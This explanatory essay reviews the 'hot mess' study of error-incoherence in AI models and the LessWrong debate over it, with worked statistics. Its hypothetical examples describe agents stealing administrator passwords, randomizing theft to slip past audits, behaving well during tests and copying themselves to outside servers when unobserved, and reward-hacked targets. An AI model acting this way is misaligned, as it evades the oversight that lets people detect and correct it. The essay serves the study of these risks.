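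This is plausible for common failures. Agent T, the server manager that exceeds its permissions in 2 runs out of 100, has about a 13 percent chance of getting through 100 test runs without a lapse, and almost no chance of getting through 500. But a 100-run test has a 99 percent chance of missing a tendency that appears in 1 run in 10,000, and that tendency would still appear about 100 times in a million runs of ordinary use. The test must also include whatever triggers the behaviour. If T takes passwords only when an old note seems to give permission, engineers who test it on servers without such notes will never see this.

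So "obvious" is too strong, although the contrast holds. More testing under more realistic conditions will uncover more of T's failures, but it can fail completely against a system like Agent M, which behaves well when it expects an audit. Such a system could even fake a little incoherence to look harmless.

He also wrote that if intelligence and coherence began to rise together, people should worry that the resulting systems might show "the more scary type of misalignment". His view is more useful than a plain reassurance because he named an observation that would count against it.

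The sign is harder to use in practice. Coherence would rise too if developers succeeded in building a model that reliably does what its users ask, so someone would still have to find out which goal the model had come to pursue coherently. Observers would also need a measure of coherence they can agree on, and the six raters didn't agree.

Sohl-Dickstein suggested measurements that could replace their opinions. For an animal or an organization, one could estimate the share of its scarcest resource, such as food, money or staff time, that goes to activities with no direct link to its survival or mission. He conceded that this would involve awkward choices, such as whether a charity's fundraising counts as part of its mission. For a machine learning model, one could measure how much its performance varies with the wording of a task or the random seed used in training. His later study with Hägele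 and colleagues used a version of this idea, comparing a model's repeated answers to the same question.

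## Do AI errors become less consistent as tasks get longer?

Errors became less consistent as tasks got longer in the models that Hägele and colleagues tested in summer 2025. The longer a model spent reasoning or acting, the larger the share of its error that came from differences between runs. Their paper appeared in early 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICLR accepted it. The result about length is much firmer than the one about model size. Some later studies found that wrong answers often match.

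### Splitting an error in two

Suppose a model answers the same two-option question 100 times. We can write each answer as a pair of numbers, (1, 0) if it is right and (0, 1) if it is wrong. An answer's squared error, or Brier score, is the sum of the squared differences between its two numbers and those of the target, (1, 0), so a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1² + 1² = 2.

Now let y be the target, f the answer in one run, and m the average answer over all runs. The miss in a single run is y − f, which is the same as (y − m) + (m − f). Squaring it gives

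(y − m)² + (m − f)² + 2(y − m)(m − f).

The last term averages to zero over all the runs, because y − m never changes and the answers lie above their own average exactly as much as below it. That leaves

average error = (y − m)² + average of (m − f)².

The squared bias, (y − m)², is the squared distance from the target y to the average answer m. The variance is the average of (m − f)², the squared distance between each answer f and the average answer. Error-incoherence is the variance divided by the error.

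If the model is wrong in 20 of the 100 runs, its average answer is (0.8, 0.2). The squared bias is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. The squared distance from the average is 0.08 for each of the 80 right answers and 1.28 for each of the 20 wrong ones, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.08 + 0.2 × 1.28 = 0.32. Squared bias and variance add up to 0.4, which matches the average over 100 runs when each of the 20 wrong answers has a squared error of 2. Error-incoherence is the variance's share of that total, 0.32 / 0.4 = 0.8.

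| What the model does | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two options, wrong in 20 runs of 100 | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.8 |
| Two options, wrong in 50 runs of 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Two options, wrong every time | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Four options, blind guessing | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| Four options, always wrong, wrong answers spread evenly | 1.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Blind guessing among four options scores only 0.5, because the guesser's average answer is also wrong. With definite answers like these, a model scores close to 1 only if it is nearly always right.

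On a two-option question, error-incoherence is the share of runs that the model gets right. Over a set of such questions, if you pick one of the model's wrong answers at random, error-incoherence is the chance that another run would get that question right. If a model always gets nine questions right and always misses the tenth, its error-incoherence is 0. If it instead misses each of the ten questions one time in ten, it is just as accurate, but its error-incoherence is 0.9.

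When statistics textbooks split error into bias and variance, each "run" is a separate round of training, so the variance measures how much the resulting models disagree with each other. Hägele and colleagues instead sampled one finished model many times, so their variance measures how much a model disagrees with itself. This moves some errors from variance to bias. Suppose a developer trains ten models, and each consistently gives a different wrong answer to the same question. The textbook method would count much of this error as variance, but sampling any one of the ten repeatedly would show pure bias.

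The study's main charts use KL divergence instead of the Brier score. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another and heavily penalizes confident mistakes. Like the Brier score, it splits into bias and variance, and the researchers got the same pattern with both measures. They did not report error-incoherence for right-or-wrong scoring, because bias and variance don't add up properly across a set of questions under that scoring.

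### Exam questions, code and questions about shutdown

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Qwen3, a family of models with publicly available weights. All are reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before answering. For exam questions, the researchers used GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects.

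The researchers collected 30 answers per question by putting ten different sets of example questions before the real one and taking three answers for each set. The variance therefore includes sensitivity to the choice of examples, which should make no difference. They asked the commercial models for a probability for every option instead of a single letter, which let the models express uncertainty. At most 1.8 percent of the responses had the wrong format. To check the sample size, the researchers collected 100 answers per question from o3-mini and found that the averages over all questions settled at around 30 samples, though figures for a single question could still change.

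They then sorted the questions by how long the models reasoned about them. As reasoning grew longer, accuracy fell and both bias and variance rose. Variance rose faster, so error-incoherence went up in every model. The models largely agreed on which questions needed long reasoning, but human difficulty labels for the GPQA questions predicted reasoning length poorly.

SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix real software bugs. The researchers ran each model 30 times on the 500 tasks of its Verified subset, letting it type commands for up to 250 messages or one hour. They scored each unit test, a small program that checks one piece of behaviour, instead of marking the whole fix as right or wrong. If a test passes in 24 of 30 runs, its squared bias is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and its variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, so its error-incoherence is 0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16) = 0.8. Runs with more actions again had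 less consistent errors, though the strength of this trend differed between models.

The time limit may account for part of that. When a run hit it, the researchers treated the code as unchanged, so every test that the fix should have turned from fail to pass counted as a failure. A task that takes a model about 250 messages will sometimes finish in time and sometimes not, which adds variance where runs are long. The score doesn't distinguish a run that times out from one that produces a bad fix. The LessWrong post *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues more broadly that the measure combines at least three mechanisms with different causes and remedies.

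The third group of tests, on safety, used questions that Perez and colleagues published in 2023, such as whether a model would accept changes to its goals or being switched off. The researchers treated the answer labelled safe as the correct one. Across 30 samples of one question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options almost every time. The researchers picked that question because its variance was among the highest in the set, so it isn't typical.

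These safety results are noisier than the others. In the appendix, the researchers left out question sets that showed no noticeable trend, which weakens the claim that the pattern holds everywhere. They also removed the answer options, let the models reply freely, and used an OpenAI program to convert each reply into a list of numbers, with similar numbers for similar meanings. With few exceptions, the replies varied more when the models reasoned longer. This test measured only variance, because a free reply has no exact target for calculating bias. All of these tests measure how models answer questions about a shutdown, which may differ from how they would act.

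### Is the result trivial?

One commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* thought AI errors do become less consistent as tasks get longer. The commenter argued that this is unsurprising because models make more mistakes on complex tasks, and there is no reason to expect a consistent wrong aim to grow with complexity, so the share of inconsistent errors rises.

More errors don't automatically raise error-incoherence. On a two-option question, the score is the share of runs the model gets right, so it falls as the model errs more often. Harder questions could just as easily include more that the model gets wrong every time. The rise in error-incoherence with longer reasoning is therefore a real finding about how these models fail. When a question takes long reasoning, a model that answers wrongly is more likely to get it right on another run.

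Wrong answer keys may explain some of this pattern. The researchers assumed that every key was correct. If a key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer every time appears to make a perfectly consistent error. Bad keys do occur. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) dropped 24 of 50 customer-service tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in them. On easy questions, where models seldom err, a few bad keys could make up much of the measured error and make it look more systematic than it is. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this affects the GPQA and MMLU results.

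### Does longer thinking cause the inconsistency?

Models tend to reason longer on harder questions, so a trend across questions can't separate the effect of length from that of difficulty. Hägele and colleagues therefore also split the runs on each GPQA question at the median reasoning length. The longer half was about as accurate as the shorter half, but its errors were much less consistent. Splitting the SWE-bench runs by number of actions gave the same result.

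They also varied the reasoning budget, a setting for how much a model thinks. It ranged from low to medium to high for OpenAI's models, and from about 1,000 to 16,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for Sonnet 4. A bigger budget improved accuracy and slightly reduced error-incoherence in every model except Sonnet 4. This reduction was far smaller than the increase in error-incoherence when a model happened to think longer than usual.

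This contrast suggests that long reasoning is partly a symptom of the model having trouble. For example, a run may become long because the model finds two options plausible and goes back and forth between them. If extra reasoning itself made answers less consistent, a larger reasoning budget should make them less consistent too.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, also on LessWrong, explains the comparison within questions differently. For many questions, a short plausible argument can support only a few of the answer options, while a long one can support more. If so, the pattern comes from the questions and would appear whichever model answered them. The post's author doesn't dispute the correlation, only that it reveals something about the models.

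There is some evidence that forcing a model to reason for too long makes its answers less consistent. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports that when Ghosal and colleagues (2025) pushed reasoning models past the point where they would have stopped, the answers became more varied and less accurate. Ghosal and colleagues extended the reasoning by inserting the word "Wait", and Hägele and colleagues caution that this may not resemble what happens when a model overthinks on its own.

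The correlation alone is enough to predict whether failures on long jobs will be erratic, as long as future jobs resemble the tested ones. But anyone hoping to make a model more consistent by shortening its reasoning needs to know that length causes the inconsistency, and the budget results suggest that shortening it could backfire.

### Do larger models err less consistently?

The evidence on whether larger models make more consistent errors is mixed. Qwen3 models of several sizes answered MMLU questions, which were sorted into groups by how long the 32-billion-parameter version reasoned about them. (Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and their count is the usual measure of its size.) Larger models made more consistent errors on the easy groups but less consistent errors on the hardest group.

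Both bias and variance shrink as models grow, so a rise in error-incoherence, which is variance's share of the error, doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are less consistent. Suppose a small model has a squared bias of 0.6 and a variance of 0.3 on some hard questions, and a large model has 0.3 and 0.2. The large model is less biased and varies less from run to run, but its error-incoherence is 0.4, against 0.33 for the small one, because its bias fell proportionally more than its variance. This is roughly what happened with Qwen3. Its bias fell at a similar rate in every group of questions, while its variance fell much more slowly in the hardest group than in the easy ones.

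The researchers repeated the exercise on GPQA and with two other model families, Google's Gemma 3 and Meta's Llama 3. On the hardest MMLU questions, error-incoherence rose with model size for Gemma 3 but not for Llama 3. The abstract nevertheless stresses that larger models were more incoherent "in several settings". *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects to this emphasis. According to the post, the charts show that Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell with size on four of the five question groups and rose only slightly on the hardest, and that Qwen3's increases look like noise.

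The results for commercial models are also inconclusive. A commenter who defended the study noted that Sonnet 4 was more consistent than OpenAI's smaller models on some tasks and less consistent on others, and that Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 4 was less consistent than Sonnet 4 on one task. The objection to the abstract seems fair. The researchers' summary on Anthropic's website is better balanced, since it calls the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". The results still support the weaker claim that making these models bigger did not reliably make their errors more consistent. In a statistical fit to the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence much better than model size did.

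### Training a model to imitate an optimizer

The researchers also wanted a setting in which they controlled the goal. They chose a bowl-shaped mathematical function in four dimensions,

f(x) = ½(x − b)ᵀA(x − b),

where x is a position, b is the bottom of the bowl, and the matrix A makes the bowl much steeper in some directions than in others. A simple hand-written optimizer started at a random point and took small steps of fixed size downhill. The researchers recorded 20,000 such journeys of 4,096 steps each, wrote the positions and steps out as strings of digits, and trained small transformers (the type of network behind language models) to predict the next step. The transformers had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters.

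Each transformer then generated its own 2,048-step paths from 4,096 starting points, feeding each predicted step back in to get the next position. A model that had learned the task perfectly would end each path close to the bottom. The bias is the distance from the bottom to the average endpoint, and the variance is the scatter of the endpoints.

Error incoherence, the share of error due to variance, rose as trajectories got longer at every model size. As models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, so variance made up more of the remaining error. The smallest models followed the right path for a while, then lost it and got stuck, which limited the spread of their endpoints. The researchers conclude that as models grow, they learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

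This is the study's clearest evidence that greater model size increases error-incoherence, but the experiment is very different from a language model doing ordinary tasks. The transformers always chose their most likely prediction, so the same starting point always produced the same path. "Variance" here therefore measures differences between paths from different starting points, whereas in the other experiments it measures differences between attempts at the same question.

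*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* adds that a small model misses the bottom because it lacks ability, and that this kind of bias is nothing like having a bad goal. The commenter who defended the study replied that the result is still evidence, of uncertain strength, that models learn the right target before they become good at reaching it. That seems right for this experiment, but the recorded paths all led to the same point, so the experiment can't show what a model learns when its training examples fit several goals or when the target itself is wrong. Hägele and colleagues believe that none of their tasks had a badly chosen target to any meaningful degree.

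### Averaging several answers

Combining answers makes a model's errors more consistent. The researchers sampled 320 answers from o4-mini for each GPQA question, averaged the probabilities in batches of up to 32, and treated each average as a single answer. The variance fell as 1/E, where E is the number of answers in a batch, and the bias stayed the same.

In the worked example above, with a squared bias of 0.08 and a variance of 0.32, averaging four answers would cut the variance to 0.08 and error-incoherence to 0.5. Averaging 32 answers would cut the variance to 0.01 and error-incoherence to about 0.11. Total error would fall from 0.4 to 0.09, but averaging more answers could not reduce it below the squared bias of 0.08.

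People more often use a majority vote, which gives a sense of how much of a real model's error can be removed. Althoubi asked eight models for eight answers to each problem and took the most common one. Voting removed about a quarter of the errors on 500 competition maths problems. On four other sets, it removed about 16 percent for reasoning models and 9 percent for other models. Most of the errors remained, either because the model got the problem wrong in most runs or because its wrong answers matched.

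Averaging is also hard to apply when a model takes actions. A model can answer an exam question 32 times, but it usually can't retry a task 31 more times after deleting a file. Hägele and colleagues therefore call the method impractical for real-world tasks, though they expect other kinds of error correction to have a similar effect.

### Noise that accumulates

Hägele and colleagues offer an explanation for their results but did not test it. They describe a language model as a dynamical system, meaning a system whose next state depends on its present one, because each word the model writes depends on the words before it. Few dynamical systems move steadily towards a fixed goal. Developers have to train a model to do so, and the researchers see no reason to expect this to be easier than training any other property. They add that random variation tends to build up as the model writes unless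 something corrects it, and that real-world mistakes often can't be undone.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* includes a good rebuttal, written by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.5, to the claim that optimizers are vanishingly rare among dynamical systems. Systems that write grammatical English are just as rare, yet training produces them because it doesn't pick systems at random. We therefore can't predict what training will produce from rarity alone.

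The idea that noise accumulates is more plausible, but it implies that variance grows, not necessarily that it makes up a growing share of the error. Suppose that at every step a model's work drifts by 0.1 in the same wrong direction and also moves at random with a variance of 1. After 10 steps, the squared bias is (10 × 0.1)² = 1 and the variance is 10, so error-incoherence is about 0.91. After 100 steps, both are 100 and error-incoherence is 0.5. After 1,000 steps, the squared bias is 10,000 and the variance only 1,000, so error-incoherence falls to about 0.09. A steady drift, however slight, eventually outweighs the noise. For error-incoherence to keep rising with length, something must limit the systematic error while the random error grows, and the study doesn't identify what that might be.

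The researchers looked for signs of self-correction in Qwen3's written reasoning by counting how often it contained the word "Wait". On GPQA, the count had no clear relation to error-incoherence. On MMLU, errors were less consistent when the reasoning contained more "Waits", which may reflect excessive second-guessing. They did not study the question further.

### Contrary results and newer models

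Two papers from autumn 2026 found that wrong answers often converge. Althoubi compared two sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on and off, using five sets of problems and eight answers per problem. He calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem would be identical. That chance was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. On GPQA's hardest subset, it rose from 0.65 to 0.77 for the smaller model and from 0.61 to 0.74 for the larger one. Reasoning also makes a model right more often, so Althoubi repeated the analysis on only the problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The chance was again higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

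This seems to contradict the hot mess result, but the two measures respond to different things. If q is the share of runs in which a model gets a question wrong and C is the chance that two of its wrong answers match, then with definite answers and squared error

error-incoherence = 1 − q(1 + C)/2.

If a model gets a question wrong half the time, raising C, the agreement among its wrong answers, from 0.65 to 0.77 lowers error-incoherence from about 0.59 to 0.56. But if reasoning also cuts the wrong runs from 50 to 40 percent, error-incoherence rises to about 0.65. The wrong answers agree more with each other, but a larger share of the error comes from variance because the model is right more often. The experiments also differ. Althoubi switched reasoning on and off, whereas Hägele and colleagues compared longer reasoning with shorter. Both results can therefore be true, though Althoubi's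 rules out the idea that a model's mistakes become more varied whenever it reasons.

In *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, Shen and Yao (2026) collected 20 answers to each question and examined the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers often clustered on a single option, more so in larger models and in models built for reasoning. Because this method selects questions where bias is already large, it can't show what share of all errors is systematic. In another test, Qwen3-8B answered immediately and then again after reasoning. When its immediate answer was wrong, it gave the same wrong answer after reasoning in 26 percent of cases on a general knowledge test and 62 percent on a set of narrative puzzles.

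Both papers appeared in 2026 but focus on Qwen3 models from 2025. For newer models, the best evidence comes from Rabanser and colleagues, who tested 15 models, some as recent as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. Each model had five attempts at each of 165 tasks that require web browsing and other tools, and at each of 26 customer-service tasks. They measured outcome consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeed. The score is 1 if a model always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time.

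The scores were low throughout, and the newest models did not reliably do better. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, which the researchers suggest may be because larger models know more ways to approach a task. That fits the weak version of the finding about size. The results fit the finding about length less clearly. As the browsing tasks got harder, across three levels of difficulty, some models became more consistent and others less. For most models, though, the amount of computing they used became less predictable on the hardest tasks.

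Outcome consistency also differs from error-incoherence. A model that succeeds in four attempts out of five and a model that succeeds in one out of five both have an outcome consistency of 0.36, but their error-incoherence would be 0.8 and 0.2 respectively. A model could therefore become less consistent by one measure and more consistent by the other.

*Beyond pass@1* (2026) points to a similar gap in research on long tasks. Studies that measure the task length at which a model succeeds half the time don't show whether it handles every such task the same way or does some runs perfectly and fails badly in others. The paper cites a 2024 result in which GPT-4o completed 61 percent of customer-service tasks on one attempt but succeeded in all eight attempts on only 25 percent. The second figure would have been about 2 percent if GPT-4o had been equally likely to fail at every task, and 61 percent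 if it had been perfectly consistent on each task. So it could do some of the tasks reliably, while its success on others varied from run to run. But those tasks take only minutes, and none of these later studies calculated error-incoherence, so it is unknown whether the trend with length holds for 2026 models.

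## Does inconsistent failure show that there is no dangerous goal?

A model that fails differently from run to run may still have a dangerous goal. It could act on that goal only occasionally, or hide it during tests while making ordinary mistakes. Inconsistent failures are some evidence against a dangerous goal, but only weak evidence in the tests that Hägele and colleagues ran. Their paper nonetheless concludes that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will probably not fit "pursuit of any stable goal".

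In February 2026, LessWrong user RobertM criticized that conclusion in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. Members of the research team replied in the comments, as did several outsiders, including David Johnston, who defended parts of the study.

### The name and the emphasis

RobertM complained that the paper gives "incoherence" a technical meaning and then draws conclusions that only follow from the everyday one. An incoherent agent in the everyday sense is muddled and gets little done, but a model whose rare errors vary may be extremely effective. Another commenter recalled a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", which describes the mistake of building something, naming it after a human trait, and then presenting experiments on it as discoveries about the trait. The findings apply to the trait only if the two are alike in every way that matters.

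The team mostly accepted this. The co-author who proposed a narrower name also agreed that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The paper and its accompanying blog post now use "error-incoherence". In a later reply, the team apologized for the blog post, which they had put together much more hastily than the paper.

Hägele and colleagues' revised blog post differs in several other ways from the original, as RobertM quoted it. "Our results are evidence" became "our results are a piece of evidence". A claim that the results shift alignment priorities became a recommendation to worry relatively more about reward hacking. The researchers also added a warning that they can't confidently measure open-ended goals or hidden objectives. This warning replaced a correct reminder that incoherent AI isn't safe AI, which RobertM had dismissed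 as "slop".

The team did not change everything RobertM objected to, and kept the abstract's emphasis on larger models being more incoherent "in several settings". In the comments, the team defended this by pointing to three comparisons of intelligence with error-incoherence. Error-incoherence clearly rose with intelligence in two of them, the 2023 survey and the small transformers trained to imitate an optimizer, while the Qwen3 results were mixed. RobertM gives no weight to those two, because he thinks the survey has nothing to do with a system's ability to cause harm and the small transformers failed through lack of skill. He had overstated his own case too. He originally wrote that coherence increased with size in almost every experiment, and changed this to "remained unchanged or increased" in most of them after Johnston objected.

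The study's fallback argument is that smarter models will take on longer tasks, and errors on longer tasks are less consistent, so smarter models' errors will be less consistent overall. This is reasonable if the tasks are long for the model doing them. But the study measured length by how much a model reasoned or how many actions it took, and a stronger model may need fewer steps for the same task.

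### Why a rare act scores 0.98

RobertM's best-known example is a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Nearly all of its error is variance, so its error-incoherence is about 0.999. He asked whether this should reassure him that the model won't pursue goals contrary to his interests.

The answer depends on what the score measures when the error is a yes-or-no act, such as taking a password. As on a two-option question, the score is the share of runs in which the model does the right thing. If the model commits the act in a share p of its runs, the squared bias is p² and the variance is p(1 − p). They add up to p, so

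error-incoherence = 1 − p.

| Share of runs with the act | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 0.000001 | 0.000999 | 0.999 |
| 2 percent | 0.0004 | 0.0196 | 0.98 |
| 50 percent | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 100 percent | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first row nearly matches RobertM's example, in which a model does the wrong thing about once in a thousand runs. The score for a single yes-or-no act is 1 minus the rate of the act. An act that occurs in 2 percent of runs therefore scores 0.98, whether the model misread a note, followed a hidden goal that it judged safe to act on in those runs, or drew a random number to decide.

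The team replied that having RobertM's hypothetical model would be a much better situation, because any unintended goal it pursued would not be consistent across copies or over time. The low rate is good news, but the high score is not further good news in this case, because it follows from the rate.

The score does add information when a test covers many situations. Suppose one model commits the act once in 1,000 runs in each of 1,000 situations, while another always commits it in one situation and never in the other 999. They have the same overall rate, but the first scores 0.999 and the second scores 0. Engineers could find the first model's problem by repeating any test often enough. They could run the second model a million times and miss its problem if they never tried the one situation that triggers it, but once they found that situation, they could reproduce the failure every time.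 So the score helps predict how a failure will recur, but it doesn't identify the cause.

### Must harder tasks produce less consistent errors?

The paper calls the length result "perhaps unsurprising". Harder tasks can bring consistent mistakes as well as varied ones, but the commenter who called the result trivial assumed that mistakes vary unless a goal makes them consistent. A model that is wrong half the time on each of ten questions has an incoherence score of 0.5, while one that always misses the same five scores 0. A model that had learned a false fact about chemistry would miss the same questions every time, even without a goal.

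That answers the commenter well, but it also weakens the paper's use of its own measure. The paper presents bias as the sign of misalignment and variance as the sign of an accident. On exam questions, though, bias mostly shows what a model reliably gets wrong. If consistent errors there don't reveal a bad goal, finding few of them is at most weak evidence that the model doesn't have one.

*the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* offers a way to look for the causes of inconsistent failures. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files late in a long job. It may have lost track of an instruction it read thousands of words earlier, it may have failed to look up something it could easily have checked, or it may have considered everything relevant and still chosen badly. The author proposes rerunning such failures with the instruction repeated just before the decision, and then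 with an explicit way to ask for more information. Failures that persist after both changes would be failures of values. The author expects lost instructions to explain most of the inconsistency in long runs, but hadn't run the tests.

They would be worth running, but a model that hides its goals might also behave better after a reminder, because the reminder suggests that someone is paying attention.

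### When being unpredictable is the best strategy

Another commenter on *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that the best strategy is often random. If a goalkeeper always dives left, opponents will soon aim their penalties to the right. A perfect player of such games would seem very inconsistent when measured over many matches.

The same can be true of power-seeking. Suppose Agent M, the maximizer that manages a company's servers, gains 1 if it takes the administrator's password unnoticed and loses 9 if an audit catches it. The company loses 2 whenever it audits, which prevents any harm, and loses 100 if a theft goes unnoticed. If M never took the password, the company would stop auditing, and M would do better by taking it. If M always took it, the company would always audit.

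The situation is stable only if both sides randomize. M takes the password in 2 percent of runs, so an audit's expected benefit equals its cost (0.02 × 100 = 2). The company audits 10 percent of runs, so M's expected gain from a theft is zero (0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 9 = 0). This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone.

M now has an error-incoherence of 0.98, the same as Agent T, which takes the password in 2 runs out of 100 by accident. But M is still a coherent maximizer. If the company stopped auditing, M would start taking the password every time, while T's rate would stay the same. Changing the incentives and watching whether the rate changes would therefore distinguish them better than repeating the same test.

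The randomizing objection hardly affects the data that Hägele and colleagues collected, though, because nobody gains by answering a physics question at random when they know the answer. The objection matters when someone extends the result to systems that have opponents, including the people who oversee them.

### Different goals in different runs

The team's reassurance that a bad goal would not persist "across time" goes further than its evidence. Error-incoherence compares the results of separate runs, and even the finding about length comes from comparing short runs with long ones. Neither measures whether a model keeps changing its aim within a run. The co-author who proposed the new name listed consistency within a single transcript among the things the study had not examined.

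Suppose that in every run an agent abandons its task and competently completes one of 50 other projects, each equally likely. Under squared error its incoherence score is 0.49, close to the 0.5 of a model that guesses between two answers. Yet in each run the agent steadily pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Whether that is dangerous depends on what the projects are and how much the agent can achieve in a single run.

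Johnston considered a similar agent and thought it would be unstable, because an agent that picks its objective at random has to remember what it picked. If it loses much of what it knew yesterday, it will probably pick a different objective today and end up flailing despite its abilities. He is probably right about an agent that starts fresh each day. An agent that keeps notes, or that finishes the project in one long run, wouldn't have this problem.

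### Would a schemer show up?

RobertM also wrote that the paper "basically assumes away" deceptive schemers. The team replied that a schemer consistently brings about an outcome that people don't want, so its failures would be mostly bias and fit easily into their framework.

Both are right about different moments. Suppose a schemer does its best on ten test tasks and gets each one wrong in 1 percent of runs through ordinary slips. Its error-incoherence is 0.99. Later, when nobody is watching, it copies itself to an outside server every time it gets the chance. Those runs would show pure bias and score 0, but nobody would measure them, because the schemer waits until it is unobserved. RobertM argued in a later reply that a schemer can look "incoherent" but friendly for as long as the measurement lasts.

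The framework can therefore describe scheming, but the experiments could not have detected it. The researchers needed tasks with a definite right answer to calculate bias, and a competent schemer would try to give that answer. Their shutdown questions have the same limitation, because a schemer has good reason to choose the answer labelled safe. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that finding hidden goals remains an important problem.

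### What inconsistent failures are evidence for

Johnston made the best case that the results still bear on dangerous goals. He began with the claim, accepted by many people who worry about AI catastrophe, that capabilities generalize further than alignment. On this view, a model trained on enough tasks becomes good at achieving things in general, even in situations unlike its training, but training doesn't determine what it will try to achieve there. Such a model would fail by competently doing the wrong thing. Since it could identify the best way to achieve its goal, it would usually do the same thing each time.

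He cited an agent that learned to play a video game in which it had to reach a coin. The agent learned to travel right instead, which earned full marks while the coin was at the right-hand end of each level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still travelled right, so its failures were skilled and consistent.

If alignment generalizes at least as far as capabilities do, a model in an unfamiliar situation would still try to do what its makers wanted, and would fail by getting confused. Confusion may depend on chance or on trivial details of the wording, so there is no particular reason to expect the same failure twice. Inconsistent failures are therefore more likely if alignment generalizes this far, and observing them is some evidence that it does.

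Inconsistent failures are evidence that alignment is keeping up, but the strength of that evidence depends on the test. Suppose someone thinks alignment is equally likely to keep up or lag behind. On an exam, they might expect inconsistent failures with probability 0.9 if it keeps up and 0.8 if it lags, because even a model with bad aims would normally try to pass. Seeing such failures would lower their estimate that alignment lags behind from 50 percent to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.9), or about 47 percent. On a test where good and bad aims lead to different actions, the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.3, and the same observation would lower their estimate to 25 percent.

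The exam and coding tests are much closer to the first kind. Johnston considered the results extremely weak evidence that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. He still welcomed the study, because people have argued about capabilities and alignment for years with little theoretical or experimental work on the claim.

The team puts more weight on the results. Researchers have found that a model's total error falls predictably as the model grows, and such trends often hold from toy systems to the largest models. The team expects trends in the parts of the error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. RobertM objected to drawing conclusions about the minds of superintelligent systems from tiny models. The team's method has a good record when researchers extend a trend in one measured quantity. Here, though, the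 trend with model size was mixed, and a share of exam errors doesn't measure a model's goals, however far the trend is extended.

### Are optimizers too rare to expect?

The paper supports its expectations with the claim that systems which optimize a fixed objective are "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. This means that a randomly drawn system has zero probability of being one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly a half. RobertM called the claim a vacuous attempt to define superintelligence out of existence, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the rebuttal about grammatical English.

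The team replied that the rebuttal was correct "and is the point". Nearly every useful property is that rare, so developers have to work for each one, and a model becomes an optimizer only through training. But the same is true of alignment, and the argument, which the revised paper still contains, gives no reason to think that training will produce alignment before a skilled optimizer.

RobertM's stronger point was that AI companies are working very hard to build systems that reliably solve difficult problems over long periods. The team said those companies are reducing total error but putting no meaningful pressure on how the remaining error divides into bias and variance. They added that a model trained until it made no errors would be a perfect optimizer, but it would also be perfectly aligned with its training goal.

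That last step holds only for the situations that training covers. The agent that learned to run right met its training goal perfectly until someone moved the coin. Several goals can fit the same training equally well, so a model can reach zero error without anyone knowing which one it has learned.

### When the training target is wrong

Even perfect alignment with the training goal would not be enough if the goal were wrong. Hägele and colleagues therefore divide bias into two parts:

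bias = (average gap between behaviour and the training target) + (gap between the training target and what people intended).

They call the first part BIAS_MESA and the second BIAS_SPEC, short for specification. A more capable model gets closer to its training target and varies less around it, so BIAS_MESA and the variance both shrink. BIAS_SPEC doesn't shrink, because it comes from the developers' choice of target. The researchers worry that it would make up most of the error in very capable models.

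The table below gives an example with made-up numbers where the two gaps point in the same direction. In the last column, the developers have set a target 0.3 away from what they intended.

| Model | Gap from training target | Variance | Error-incoherence if the target is right | Error-incoherence if the target is off by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Large | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.94 | 0.25 |
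| Perfectly trained | 0 | 0 | No error | 0 |

When the target is right, the large model's few remaining errors are almost all variance, as the hot mess view predicts, but when the target is wrong, the same improvement in training makes the errors more consistent. The large model's total error is still much smaller than the small model's, at about 0.16 against 1.04, but most of it comes from consistently pursuing the wrong target.

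Agent M could arise if a company wants working servers but rewards a system for having few open repair requests. A system that learned this target perfectly would always close requests without repairing anything. It would also have M's reasons for taking extra access.

If the researchers are right about their own tasks, their measurements belong in the column where the target is right. The team made an exception for the other column in its reply to RobertM. It told him that his hypothetical model would be a better position to be in, but that this reassurance doesn't apply to a model whose developers directly trained it to pursue a goal contrary to his interests.

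## How stable are the preferences and power-seeking tendencies of current models?

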